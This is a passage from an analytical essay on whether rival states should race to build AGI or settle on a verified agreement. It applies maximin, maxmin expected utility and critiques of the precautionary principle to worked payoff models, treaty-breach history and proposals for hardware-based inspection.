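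Many of these arguments succeed only against unilateral restraint. The American Enterprise Institute warned that China would gain an advantage if America stopped and China did not, but this would not follow if both agreed to stop and each could check on the other. Trump's concern for American leadership does count against a mutual agreement, but it is a reason to want to win and has little to do with the worst case. Ash comes closest to a worst-case argument against settlement because he thinks compliance with any treaty would be nearly impossible to enforce, though he leaves the defence of that claim for another post.

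The case against settlement therefore depends on the further premise that a party could not discover a rival's breach in time to respond. If so, a settlement may become unilateral restraint without the restrained party knowing it.

In the RAND collection, the political scientist Sarah Kreps gives a different reason for speed. She thinks the greatest danger lies in a long period before AGI in which states are unsure of each other's capabilities and may miscalculate. A faster and more transparent race would shorten that period. Miles Brundage answers in the same collection that competition is already making developers cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument also depends on the race being transparent, but rivals have strong reasons to hide what they are doing. A settlement with inspections might reduce the uncertainty better than a race would.

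### The worst case over the rival's move

The model by Roussel and colleagues shows how a worst-case chooser can end up racing even though a mutual pause is better for both sides. Take equal rivals in a winner-takes-all contest with low uncertainty, and let a catastrophe cost four times as much as a safe win is worth. Their formula then gives these expected utilities:

| | Rival races | Rival pauses | Worst case |
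|---|---|---|---|
| Race | −0.175 | 0.204 | −0.175 |
| Pause | −0.308 | 0.500 | −0.308 |

If the state chooses by its worst case, it races, because −0.175 is better than −0.308. If its rival reasons in the same way, both get −0.175 when they could have had 0.5. (Roussel and colleagues do not apply maximin. The verdict and the figures in the next three paragraphs are calculations from their model.)

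Racing does better because a lone pause removes little of the danger. At these payoffs, pausing adds safety worth about 0.11 but gives up a chance of a safe win worth 0.24.

Both options do worst when the rival races, so a state that follows the rule acts as if the rival were certain to race, whatever it has learned about the rival's intentions. If it used probabilities, it would pause as long as it put the chance of the rival racing below about 69%. Under maxmin expected utility, it would pause if its upper probability of the rival racing were below 69%. The case for racing at these payoffs therefore depends on whether the state can rule out a chance greater than 69% that the rival will race. It may be able to if it has signed an agreement and can inspect its rival, but it may not if it has neither safeguard.

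The table also mixes two ways of treating uncertainty, since it uses a known 15% chance that a racing winner causes a catastrophe but no probability for the rival's choice. Strict maximin would ignore the 15% as well, and the two options would tie again. Anyone who uses the table to favour racing has to trust an estimate of misalignment risk while refusing to estimate the rival's behaviour. That may be reasonable, because a rival can conceal its plans, but it needs a defence.

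### Models in which the size of the catastrophe drops out

In the model by Roussel and colleagues, pausing becomes the worst-case choice if catastrophe is bad enough. In Tan's, the severity of the catastrophe makes no difference to when the players deploy. Two equal players decide when to deploy AGI. The technology has a value $V$, deploying it costs $I$, and the player that comes second receives a share $S$ of the value. The system is safe with probability $\pi$, which rises with the time spent on safety research. If it isn't safe, both players lose $D$. The leader and the follower can then expect

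$$L = (1-S)\pi V - (1-\pi)D - I$$

$$F = S\pi V - (1-\pi)D$$

The expected loss from catastrophe, $(1-\pi)D$, appears in both lines, so it disappears when a player compares them. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. A player prefers leading to following when $V$ exceeds $I/((1-2S)\pi)$, which doesn't depend on $D$. But deployment has a positive expected value only when $V$ exceeds $(I+(1-\pi)D)/((1-S)\pi)$, which rises with $D$. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", where players rush to deploy a system even though they expect to lose by it.

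The region can be wide, and it grows as the potential catastrophe gets worse. Suppose, using invented numbers, that deployment costs 1, the follower gets nothing and the chance of catastrophe is 15%. A player will then want to deploy first once AGI is worth about 1.2. But deployment is worthwhile only if AGI is worth more than about 19 when catastrophe costs 100, or about 178 when it costs 1,000.

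Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A state that refrains from a nuclear first strike can expect to survive if its rival refrains too, so the more destructive a war would be, the more cautious both sides become. But refraining from deploying AGI doesn't protect a state whose rival deploys it.

Players who trust their own safety work more than their rival's have an even stronger motive to race. The catastrophe terms no longer cancel, and the advantage of leading includes an extra $D(\pi_{self}-\pi_{rival})$, which Tan calls the saviour premium. With the numbers above and a catastrophe loss $D$ of 100, a player who rates its own system 85% safe and its rival's 80% safe gains a premium of 5. This exceeds the cost of deployment, so the player would deploy even if AGI had no economic value. Tan finds this reasoning in past statements by Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk. It is probably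 the best worst-case argument for racing, because it starts from the fear of misaligned AI. The argument is weak, however, in that both rivals can believe they are the safer one, and at least one of them must be wrong.

The cancellation effect depends on comparing only two outcomes: leading, where the player deploys, and following, where its rival does. This leaves out the possibility that neither deploys. Inside the suicide region, the leader's payoff is below zero, so a player that expected its rival to hold back would do better by holding back too. Tan acknowledges that the model starts with the race already under way and treats the rival's acceleration as the default. As in the maximin table, the case for racing depends on assuming that the rival will race.

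The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, published a shorter policy version of the argument, in which states race because they view "guaranteed defeat and the loss of sovereignty" as worse than a shared catastrophe. The formal model doesn't depend on this ranking. Even if catastrophe were a thousand times worse than defeat, it would cancel out of the comparison between racing and holding back, as long as the player believes that holding back will not prevent it.

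Tan also predicts that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race, because it would change people's estimate of $D$ but not the prize for winning. Since the attack on Hugging Face, several AI executives have backed slower development, but neither the American nor the Chinese government has slowed its own country's development.

In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) find that cooperation can be stable if the danger is large enough. In their model, two countries each choose either a baseline pace of development or an accelerated pace with less effort to reduce risk. The first to develop AGI receives $A$ and the other receives a smaller amount, $B$. If both choose the same pace, they are equally likely to be first. If only one accelerates, the other has a chance $x$ of being first, where $x$ is less than one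 half. If either accelerates, both lose $c$.

| Expected payoff to one country | Rival at baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | $(A+B)/2$ | $xA+(1-x)B-c$ |
| Accelerated | $(1-x)A+xB-c$ | $(A+B)/2-c$ |

Accelerating against a rival at the baseline improves the expected prize by $(0.5-x)(A-B)$ and costs $c$. If the improvement exceeds the cost, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. If the cost is larger, they are in a coordination game with the same structure as the trust dilemma, so mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable.

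A country that looked only at the worst case would accelerate in both situations, however large $c$ was. Its worst case is an accelerating rival, and against such a rival it suffers the loss $c$ whatever it does. Abraham and colleagues do not make this calculation, but it follows from their table. The result depends on their assumption that one reckless country creates the whole danger. They mention the alternative, in which a second accelerating country adds to the risk. If the second country increased the loss by more than $(0.5-x)(A-B)$, holding back would be better even against an accelerating rival.

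Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly, with a probability $p$ in each round that AGI does not yet arrive. Careful development can then be worthwhile for the commercial returns it earns before AGI arrives. Suppose the net gain from accelerating alone, if AGI arrives in that round, is 0.2. With $p$ at 90%, mutual restraint is stable if the careful path earns about 0.02 more per round than accelerating alone would. With $p$ at 50%, it has to earn 0.2 more. Cooperation therefore becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer, which is also when a breach would do the most damage.

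Root (2026), another RAND author, reaches a more hopeful conclusion about the long run in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. Root finds that adding risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse and misalignment, could create conditions for cooperation.

### How often rivals cheat

Abraham and colleagues cite the Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent for restraint between adversaries, but the Soviet Union broke it on a large scale, and the other side could not prove the breach for more than a decade. After signing the convention in 1972, the Soviet Union expanded a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. American officials suspected the cause, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and President Boris Yeltsin did not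 admit that the programme had existed until 1992.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 has a better record. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991, with inspectors from each country working on the other's territory. The inspections ended in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of testing and deploying a banned missile, which Russia denied, and left the treaty in 2019.

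Two treaties are too few to estimate the probability of betrayal, but the difference between them suggests that inspections may help. The biological convention had no inspectors, while the missile treaty was most successful when it had them. Missiles are also much easier to count than pathogens, so inspections may not explain all of the difference.

AI has something in common with both. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the RAND collection, place it in a "dead zone" for arms control. Civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would have to look deep into a country's military and economic secrets to tell whether it was complying. They would prefer the leading states and companies to form a cartel that makes military systems distinguishable, for instance with watermarks or separate hardware. That might help with military uses of AI, but it would not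 reveal a civilian laboratory secretly building superintelligence. However, frontier development needs large data centres and a great deal of power, which are harder to hide than a vial of anthrax.

### The US-China talks in late 2026

By late November 2026, the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI and warn each other of danger. Bessent said on 10 November that the two countries would set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, and that he expected them to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi reached their agreement on military decisions in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi also told Trump that the two countries should keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

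Trump was much less willing to accept rules. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that on the same day he told other leaders the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI. The two governments announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The United States had tightened restrictions on advanced chips days earlier, and China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami.

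None of the announced measures limits AI development or lets either side inspect the other. The incident channel relies on each government to report its own accidents, so a government hiding a project could stay silent. The measures therefore give a cautious government little reason to lower its upper probability of betrayal, though such talks may build trust and sharing test methods would be useful groundwork for inspections.

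### What inspectors could detect

One proposal would build the inspection into the chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes AI chips with an extra processor that could prove to outsiders what the chip had been doing, or stop it from running forbidden computations. A tamper-resistant enclosure would protect the processor. Rivals that didn't trust each other's engineering could each supply part of the design, or build the enclosures for each other's chips.

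An international body would watch the factories, keep a register of chips and data centres, and test random samples. Testing one chip in 1,000 would give a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised chips, and testing one in 200 would raise this to more than 99%. Both figures assume that the tests recognise every compromised chip. Intelligence agencies would look for secret factories and for stockpiles of older chips that lacked the extra processor.

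These measures would be best at detecting large breaches. Aarne and Petrie expect that people could still obtain small amounts of unregistered computing power, though probably not enough to undermine control of the most powerful models. Stealing a finished model might be easier, because it may require compromising only one device. A software flaw could also unlock many chips at once. The technology is only a proposal, and Aarne and Petrie think existing commercial security designs are unlikely to be good enough for rival states to rely on.

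### Making betrayal harder

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to work out when a side would benefit from cheating. A kept agreement is worth 1 to each side, winning a race is worth 1.5, and losing or a catastrophe is worth 0. If the agreement collapses into a race, there is a 10% chance of catastrophe. A side that cheats first can therefore expect 1.5 × 0.9 times its chance of winning. The agreement is stable if this is less than 1, which means the cheater's chance of winning must be below 0.74. If the other side detected the cheating quickly, it could respond early and keep that chance closer to one half.

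The figure falls to 0.70 if the chance of catastrophe is 5%, and to about 0.56 if winning is worth 2. If the chance of catastrophe is above one third, cheating would not be worthwhile even for a side that was sure to beat its rival. (Aarne and Petrie give a different formula for this threshold, but their stability condition implies one third.) They also concede that most states would rather lose to other humans than be destroyed by AI. The model values both outcomes at 0, so it may understate how attractive cheating is.

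A country that is ahead in the race has less reason to join an agreement. If the United States had an 80% chance of winning, racing would be worth 1.08 to it in this model, slightly more than an equal agreement. It would join only if it put the chance of catastrophe above about 17%, or if China offered concessions that made the agreement worth more.

The 0.74 threshold concerns the temptation to cheat. A worst-case chooser also wants to know what it would have left if its rival cheated anyway. The model can answer this if both sides would have an even chance in a race from the start, which makes racing worth 0.675. (The table is a calculation from the model, not a result that Aarne and Petrie report.)

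| Chance that the first to cheat wins | Value to the betrayed side | A maxmin chooser settles if its upper probability of betrayal is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.14 | 38% |
| 0.74 | 0.35 | 50% |
| 0.60 | 0.54 | 71% |
| 0.50 | 0.675 | 100% |

In the last row, detection is so fast that cheating gives no head start. A side that settles is no worse off if betrayed than if it had raced from the beginning, and it is better off if nobody cheats. It could therefore settle on those terms even if it thought betrayal almost certain. Racing and settling would have equally bad worst cases, so plain maximin would no longer favour racing.

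Real agreements are unlikely to reach the last row. Aarne and Petrie warn that if inspectors could only detect breaches and not prevent them, both sides would still own large numbers of unrestricted chips. If the agreement then collapsed, a sudden and especially dangerous race could follow. If the chips themselves blocked forbidden work, a collapse would be less likely, but a party that found a way around the block could gain a bigger lead. Tan points out that monitoring calms both sides while AGI is far off, but as AGI gets close, a lagging country may learn from it that it is about to lose and be tempted to deploy an unsafe system first.

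Tan's remedy is to share the prize. In the invented example where catastrophe counts as a loss of 100, the suicide region disappears if the follower is sure of getting about 48% of the benefits. Such a promise is hard to enforce against a winner with overwhelming power, so the sharing would have to begin before anyone won. Another approach is to make defeat less damaging. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, advise the United States to build up its resilience and its ability to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, however the technology develops. Such preparations would help a party withstand betrayal, and they don't require the rival's consent.

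## The argument that precaution cuts both ways and gives no verdict

A party that settles to avoid losing control of AI and a party that races to avoid betrayal can both claim to be playing safe. Critics of the precautionary principle noticed this kind of problem long before it came up for AI, in debates about pesticides, nuclear power and genetically modified crops. The principle, which appears in many environmental treaties, is roughly that governments should act against a serious threat before the science is certain.

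People who say that precaution "cuts both ways" can mean that a precautionary rule forbids both options, ranks them as equal, fails to rank them at all, or ranks them so narrowly that a slight change in the assumptions reverses the order. The critics' arguments support some of these claims much better than others.

### Sunstein's paralyzing principle

Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, accepts weak versions of the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for delaying sensible measures. The strong version requires regulation whenever an activity poses a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. Sunstein objects that the strong version rules out every course of action, including doing nothing.

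Precautions carry risks of their own. A country that bans nuclear power will probably burn more coal. Slow approval of new medicines protects patients from dangerous drugs but also keeps effective ones from people who need them. Even spending money can lead to deaths, because poorer people tend to be less healthy. Early in George W. Bush's presidency, American officials debated a stricter limit on arsenic in drinking water that would cost more than $200 million a year and might save as few as six lives a year. On the most pessimistic estimates Sunstein cites, spending that much could itself cause about 30 deaths.

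Another of Sunstein's examples is closer to the AI race. Naval exercises may harm marine mammals, but suspending the exercises may leave a country less prepared for war. Similarly, a government that restrains its AI laboratories reduces the danger from its own systems but exposes itself to a rival that cheats.

Sunstein thinks the principle seems useful only because people overlook some of the risks. They notice dangers that come to mind easily, and they dislike losing what they have more than missing out on something new. Someone who has been reading about the attack on Hugging Face may see settlement as the obvious precaution, while someone who remembers the secret Soviet weapons programme may see racing that way. Neither has shown that the other danger is smaller. The criticism doesn't favour racing as the default either, because a principle that forbids both options gives no support to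 the one people are already pursuing.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alan Randall replies that Sunstein makes two hidden assumptions. The first is that any risk, however small, triggers the principle, whereas most official versions mention only serious dangers. This answers the arsenic example, but it doesn't help with racing and settling, since either could end in catastrophe. The second is that the risks of acting and of not acting are usually about equal. Randall is probably right that they often aren't, but people disagree about whether they are in the case of AI.

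Steel looks for a better answer in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*. One common proposal is to apply the principle only to threats that meet a minimum standard of evidence. Steel points out that this doesn't remove the contradiction if the precaution's side effects meet the standard too. Steel is also dissatisfied with the philosopher Per Sandin's proposal to judge each precaution only against the danger it is meant to prevent. On that view, giving antibiotics before surgery is precautionary because it prevents infection, even if it encourages resistant bacteria. It would be the same mistake to call settlement precautionary because it reduces the risk of misalignment, even if it raises the risk of betrayal.

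Steel thinks the answer lies in proportionality, the idea that a precaution should match the risk, but thinks this idea needs to be more precise. A consistency requirement helps by saying that nobody may use a version of the precautionary principle to justify a precaution that the same version would forbid. A version that condemns both racing and settling therefore can't justify either, and its user has to adjust it, for example by requiring more evidence or more serious harm before it applies.

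A new calculation, not Steel's, applies the consistency requirement to the two-prior example. Suppose the principle rules out any option whose upper probability of catastrophe is above some threshold. The upper probability is 40% for racing and 30% for settling. A 20% threshold rules out both options, which fails the requirement, and a 50% threshold rules out neither. Only a threshold of at least 30% but below 40% rules out racing alone, which makes settling a consistent precaution. The requirement therefore makes a verdict possible, but someone still has to justify the threshold, and a party with different upper probabilities could use the same method to justify racing.

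### Manson and the many gods

The philosopher Neil Manson made a related criticism in 2002. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, explain that Manson found three parts in every version of the principle: a damage condition, which describes the harm; a knowledge condition, which sets how much evidence is needed that the activity causes the harm; and a remedy. He then considered what he called the catastrophe principle, in which the harm is catastrophic and the knowledge condition is as weak as possible, so people must apply the remedy if, for all anyone knows, the activity could cause the catastrophe.

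Manson compared this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because unbelief might bring eternal suffering. The "many gods" objection is that there might instead be a god who rewards people for following the evidence and punishes those who believe out of self-interest. The mere possibility of eternal suffering then counts against belief as well as for it. Similarly, a precaution could always lead to catastrophe itself.

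The comparison fits racing and settling, with one difference. Nobody has evidence for the god who punishes cautious believers, but states have broken arms agreements. Those cases make betrayal harder to dismiss. They also let people try to compare the dangers using evidence, which Pascal's critics cannot do with gods.

A stricter knowledge condition would avoid Manson's objection, because most far-fetched catastrophes would no longer count. But Turner and Hartzell argue, as Manson did not, that people want a precautionary principle for cases where the science is uncertain, and that the more evidence the principle demands, the less it applies to those cases.

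For AI, a stricter condition could also favour one side. If a threat counts only when it has a close historical precedent, betrayal qualifies more easily than a misalignment catastrophe, because states have secretly broken treaties but no AI system has permanently escaped human control. The principle would then tend to recommend racing. A defender of settlement could object that the precedent for betrayal is also incomplete, since no broken treaty has led to permanent subjugation by a rival with advanced AI.

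Turner and Hartzell also find a tension between the knowledge condition and the remedy, because the less evidence people need before acting, the less they know about which measures will work. A government that has no idea how its AI might go wrong has a reason to worry, but it can't be confident that a particular limit on computing power would help. It may also have options besides abstaining and carrying on. Turner and Hartzell distinguish four responses to a risky activity: abstaining from it, making harm less likely, reducing the harm, and preparing to repair it afterwards. A settlement could combine several of these.

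They conclude that every attempt they make to state the precautionary principle precisely makes it less plausible, and they suspect that it seems plausible only because it is vague. In *Defending the Precautionary Principle against Three Criticisms*, Ahteensuu (2007) considers the charges of vagueness, incoherence and harmful side effects, and denies that they justify abandoning the principle altogether.

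### Peterson's incoherence argument

Peterson (2006), in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, claims that no version of the principle can be a reasonable rule for decisions that may have fatal outcomes. Peterson offers two mathematical proofs. The second and stronger one, as Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, presents it, shows that four conditions contradict each other:

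- **Precaution.** If two options could lead to equally bad fatal outcomes, and one is sufficiently more likely to do so, the safer option is better. The condition ignores negligible risks.
- **Archimedean condition.** If a good outcome becomes more likely at the expense of an even better one, some reduction in the likelihood of a fatal outcome exactly makes up for the loss.
- **Dominance.** If an option turns out at least as well as another in every state of the world, the other is not preferable to it.
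- **Total order.** The decision maker can rank all the options consistently.

The conflict is mainly between the Archimedean condition and the precaution condition. The Archimedean condition allows someone to be indifferent between a safer option and a riskier one with better prospects, while the precaution condition requires them to prefer the safer one. Peterson rejects the precaution condition and keeps the others.

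Peterson objects that when one option is clearly more dangerous, no benefit, however large, could change the answer his precaution condition gives. This is a different charge from paralysis, since the condition does give an answer in those cases.

One of Boyer-Kassem's three objections is that Peterson assumes people can list all the possible outcomes, when precaution may matter most if they can't. This is less of a problem if the choice between racing and settling is a case of Knightian uncertainty, where the outcomes are known by definition, but it would matter if AI could go wrong in ways nobody has imagined.

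Another objection is that the Archimedean condition assumes what a believer in precaution denies. Someone who thinks some outcomes are so bad that no benefit can make up for them should reject the trade-offs the condition demands. This is a good defence of the principle's coherence, but it doesn't help much in choosing between racing and settling. Separating catastrophes from all other outcomes doesn't determine how to compare two options that both risk catastrophe.

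Boyer-Kassem's last objection is that Peterson's precaution condition compares only the most likely way each option could end fatally. In Boyer-Kassem's example, a team must repair a leak at a nuclear plant. One method would kill the team in many unlikely situations. Another would kill the team in only one situation, but that situation is more likely than any of the others. Peterson's condition favours the first method, even if that method is more likely to kill the team overall.

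The same thing could happen with AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that racing could lead to catastrophe in five separate ways, each with a probability of 6%, and settling in only one way, with a probability of 15%. Peterson's condition favours racing because 6% is less than 15%, even though racing has a 30% chance of catastrophe in total. If someone described the five possibilities as one, "the race goes wrong", the condition would favour settling. A sensible rule shouldn't depend on how finely people divide up the ways to fail.

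Peterson replied to these objections, and Boyer-Kassem stood by them in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* (2017). Boyer-Kassem argues that Peterson has not proved the principle incoherent, but does not claim to have proved it coherent.

Stewart (2025) strengthened Peterson's result in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*. The new version drops dominance and total order, and allows for people who cannot compare some outcomes or probabilities. It also replaces the Archimedean condition with the much weaker assumption that, for at least one pair of options with the same possible outcomes, it is acceptable to choose the one sufficiently more likely to end in catastrophe. This directly contradicts precaution, under which such a choice is never acceptable. A defender of strict precaution can still deny that any such pair exists, but that is a very strong claim.

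One of Stewart's examples of severe uncertainty is whether slowing AI research would help prevent human extinction or delay improvements to millions of lives. Stewart counts one event as at least as likely as another only if that holds under every prior. In the two-prior example, racing is more likely to end in catastrophe under Prior A, and settling is more likely to under Prior B, so neither option counts as the more likely to end in catastrophe overall. Even strict precaution would therefore give no reason to prefer one over the other.

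Maxmin expected utility avoids Peterson's contradiction because it allows trade-offs. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 40% or 30% under racing, depending on the prior, and 30% or 20% under settling. Let catastrophe be worth 0, racing without catastrophe 1, and a kept settlement 0.8. Racing is more dangerous on both priors, but the rule favours it because its lowest expected utility is 0.60, compared with 0.56 for settling. Someone who thinks that no gain could justify an extra ten percentage points of catastrophe risk will consider this reckless. Maxmin expected utility is a cautious way to handle disagreement about probabilities, but it doesn't always choose the option less likely to end in disaster.

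### Four rules applied to racing and settling

These criticisms are easy to run together because each can end with someone saying that precaution gives no answer. The differences become clearer when four rules face the same choice. The table begins with the original two-prior example and then changes one assumption at a time. (All the results are new calculations.)

| Rule | Original example | A kept settlement is worth 0.8 | Betrayal is worth 0.1 | Prior B also gives racing a 40% chance of catastrophe |
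|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid any option that could end in catastrophe | Forbids both | Forbids both | Forbids both | Forbids both |
| Maximin | Tie | Tie | Settle | Tie |
| Unanimity rule | Unranked | Unranked | Unranked | Settle |
| Maxmin expected utility | Settle | Race | Settle | Settle |

Sunstein's charge of paralysis fits the first rule exactly. A party has to do something, and it breaks the rule whatever it does. Better information doesn't help unless it rules out catastrophe under one of the options.

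A tie under maximin is less serious. The rule ranks the two options equally, so a party can follow it without contradiction by choosing either, though the rule gives no guidance on which to choose. Making betrayal slightly less bad would break the tie, but changing the good outcomes would not.

The unanimity rule, which the economist Truman Bewley developed for choice under Knightian uncertainty, leaves the two options unranked because the two priors rank them differently. The options are not tied, since a small improvement to one should break a tie, but here it changes nothing. A party using the rule would rank settling above racing only if a kept settlement were worth more than about 1.29, and racing above settling only if it were worth less than about 0.67. The charge of paralysis therefore applies to this rule too, although the rule doesn't forbid anything.

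Similar methods also fail to give a verdict. Stewart discusses a rule by the philosopher Isaac Levi that permits any option that is best on at least one prior, which in the example permits both racing and settling. Sunstein recommends break-even analysis when people know the range of possible values but not the probabilities within it. Under this method, the government should go ahead with a regulation that costs $100 million and has benefits between $150 million and $5 billion, because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. In the example, the expected value of racing lies between 0.60 and 0.90, and that of settling between 0.63 and 0.81. These ranges overlap, so break-even analysis gives no answer.

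Maxmin expected utility can compare any two options, even when the priors disagree, because it scores each option by its lowest expected utility across the priors. The option with the higher score is ranked above the other, and equal scores are a tie. Anyone who calls the rule paralyzing has confused it with the unanimity rule, which uses the same set of priors but prefers one option to another only if every prior favors it.

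The verdict is fragile, since lowering the value of a kept settlement from 0.9 to 0.8 reverses it. But ordinary expected utility can be just as fragile. With the averaged prior, racing wins by the same small margin of 0.03. Maxmin expected utility differs in that its verdict depends on the most pessimistic priors, and people disagree about which of those to admit.

### When the worst outcomes tie

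Exact ties should be rare under maximin, because people who could judge outcomes precisely would nearly always find one of the two worst cases at least slightly worse than the other. For example, living under a rival's control might be slightly better or worse than living through a disaster that leaves a few survivors.

Ties become much more likely if there is a limit to how bad things can get and both options can reach it. Extinction is an obvious candidate for that limit, since it makes little difference to the ranking whether the misaligned system that kills everyone was built at home or abroad. Some people think there could be worse fates, such as permanent suffering on a huge scale. That would lower the limit, but the options might still tie if both could lead to that fate.

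Under maxmin expected utility, ties are also rare as long as the set of priors is limited. If the upper probability of catastrophe is 40% under racing, the options in the original example tie only if it is exactly one third under settling. But if a party admits every prior, the rule reduces to maximin and the options tie again. They also tie if the set merely includes one prior on which racing is certain to end in catastrophe and another on which settling is.

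### How both options could end in extinction

A rival that secretly breaks a settlement is itself racing, perhaps with less outside scrutiny than before, and may lose control of what it builds. Extinction is therefore possible whether the other party races or settles. (The argument in this subsection, with its calculations, is a new one and does not come from a published source.)

A settlement could end in extinction even if no one betrays it, because AI developed under it could turn out to be unsafe or someone outside the agreement could build a dangerous system. Inspections make these outcomes less likely, but likelihood doesn't count under maximin, so inspections would break the tie between racing and settling only if they made extinction impossible.

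The two options tie even if extinction isn't the worst outcome. Suppose a government would rather see everyone die than live under its rival. It could end up under its rival's control by settling and being betrayed, or by racing and losing. Racing and settling could each lead to either outcome, so they share the same worst case whichever outcome the government considers worse.

Extinction may still be much more likely under one option than the other. Suppose that a rival that breaks the deal has a 15% chance of losing control, the figure that Roussel and colleagues use for the winner of a race. In Prior A, where the chance of betrayal is 10%, the chance of extinction under settlement is then 1.5%, compared with 40% under racing. In Prior B, where the chance of betrayal is 30%, it is 4.5%, compared with 10% under racing.

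Maxmin expected utility takes account of this difference. If extinction is worth −4 and living under the rival is worth 0, the lowest expected utility is −1.0 for racing and 0.45 for settling. Even if every betrayal ended in extinction, the figure for settling would be −0.57, still better than racing. So when both options share the same worst outcome, maximin gives no reason to settle, but maxmin expected utility still does, provided the party's pessimistic estimates of extinction risk are higher for racing than for settling.

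Someone who wants to keep maximin could ignore very unlikely outcomes. With a cut-off of 5%, extinction would no longer count as a possible result of settling, where its probability is at most 4.5%. It would still count as a possible result of racing, so maximin would favour settlement. But if the rival had a 20% chance of losing control instead of 15%, the probability of extinction under settlement would rise to 6% and the tie would return. It's hard to see why such an important choice should depend on whether the cut-off is 5% or 7%. A cut-off also requires probabilities, which maximin was supposed to do without.

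### Sunstein's later view of maximin

In a 2024 paper, more than twenty years after *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein returned to worst-case reasoning with some sympathy. He considers four objections to using maximin under Knightian uncertainty, starting with the weakest.

One objection is that the rule is trivial. People should obviously avoid a possible catastrophe when they would give up almost nothing to do so, but real policies require larger sacrifices. Sunstein gives AI as one example, since eliminating its worst cases would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. This is a problem for a complete ban on AI, but less so for a settlement that shares the benefits, unless the settlement delays them for a long time.

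Another objection is that only someone infinitely averse to risk would follow maximin. Sunstein thinks this is wrong when people have no probabilities, because the objection assumes that they have some. But the objection has force if they know that the probability of the worst case lies in a narrow range close to zero. A government that was sure the chance of betrayal was between 0.02% and 0.05% would be foolish to base its whole AI policy on that risk.

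Some economists, including Milton Friedman, deny that Knightian uncertainty exists, arguing that people's choices reveal the probabilities they assign. Sunstein answers that an observer could also work out probabilities from his two Labradors' choices about cars and strangers, but this doesn't mean that the dogs know the real risks. He sees no good basis for saying whether the chance that AI will cause horrific harm in the next 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%.

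The objection he finds strongest is that pure uncertainty is rare. Regulators can usually say something about how likely a risk is, for instance that its probability is between 1% and 5%. He accepts this but thinks exceptions do occur, and that people face some of them now. Surveys and past treaties provide some information about racing and settling, so in that case the objection is a reason to use a set of priors instead of ignoring probabilities.

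Sunstein then suggests that anyone thinking of using maximin ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what the rule would make people give up. Suppose one option's outcomes range from −5 to 10, and another's from −6 to 15. Maximin picks the first. That is sensible if the difference between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death, but not if it is trivial and 15 is much better than 10. People can often make such judgements without any probabilities.

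Sunstein concludes that maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, the possible gains are not hugely different, and following the rule doesn't mean very large losses. Drexler's argument would help meet the condition on gains. But racers and settlers disagree about whether the condition on worst cases is met. Someone who compares extinction from racing with a betrayal that people survive will say settling has a much better worst case, while someone who thinks the betrayer may lose control of its AI will say the worst cases are the same. Sunstein's test identifies what they need to agree on but doesn't resolve the disagreement.

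Sunstein ends the paper by saying that strong protective measures are reasonable when a catastrophe has an unknown probability and waiting to learn more would be unwise, and he names AI as an example. That could support a settlement, but a government that fears betrayal could argue that staying ahead of its rival is also a protective measure. The advice is easier to apply to measures that reduce one danger without increasing the other. Sunstein counts resilience as a form of precaution, and protecting power grids and hospitals from AI-enabled attacks, for instance, would help a country whether it raced or settled.

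## How the choice of priors decides the verdict

Maxmin expected utility can always rank racing against settling, but only after someone has decided which priors to admit. Small changes in that decision can reverse the ranking. (The calculations below about racing and settling are new.)

### The flip point at one third

In the two-prior example, settling beats racing by 0.63 to 0.60. The lead disappears if the upper probability of betrayal rises from 30% to one third, because the lowest value of settling is then

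$$0.9 \times (1 - 1/3) = 0.60$$

and the two options tie. Above one third, the government races.

The lowest probabilities in the set don't affect either option's score. Suppose the government adds a prior with a 1% chance of betrayal and a 2% chance of a misalignment catastrophe. Settling is worth 0.89 under this prior and racing 0.98, but neither figure is the lowest for its option, so both scores stay the same. Adding a prior can lower an option's score but never raise it. Good news about a rival therefore helps the case for settling only if it rules out the most pessimistic priors about betrayal.

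The flip point also depends on how dangerous racing might be. With the same payoffs, a government settles if

$$\bar{p}_S < \frac{\bar{p}_R - 0.1}{0.9}$$

| Upper probability of catastrophe under racing | Settle if the upper probability of betrayal is below |
|---|---|
| 10% | never |
| 20% | 11% |
| 30% | 22% |
| 40% | 33% |
| 50% | 44% |
| 75% | 72% |

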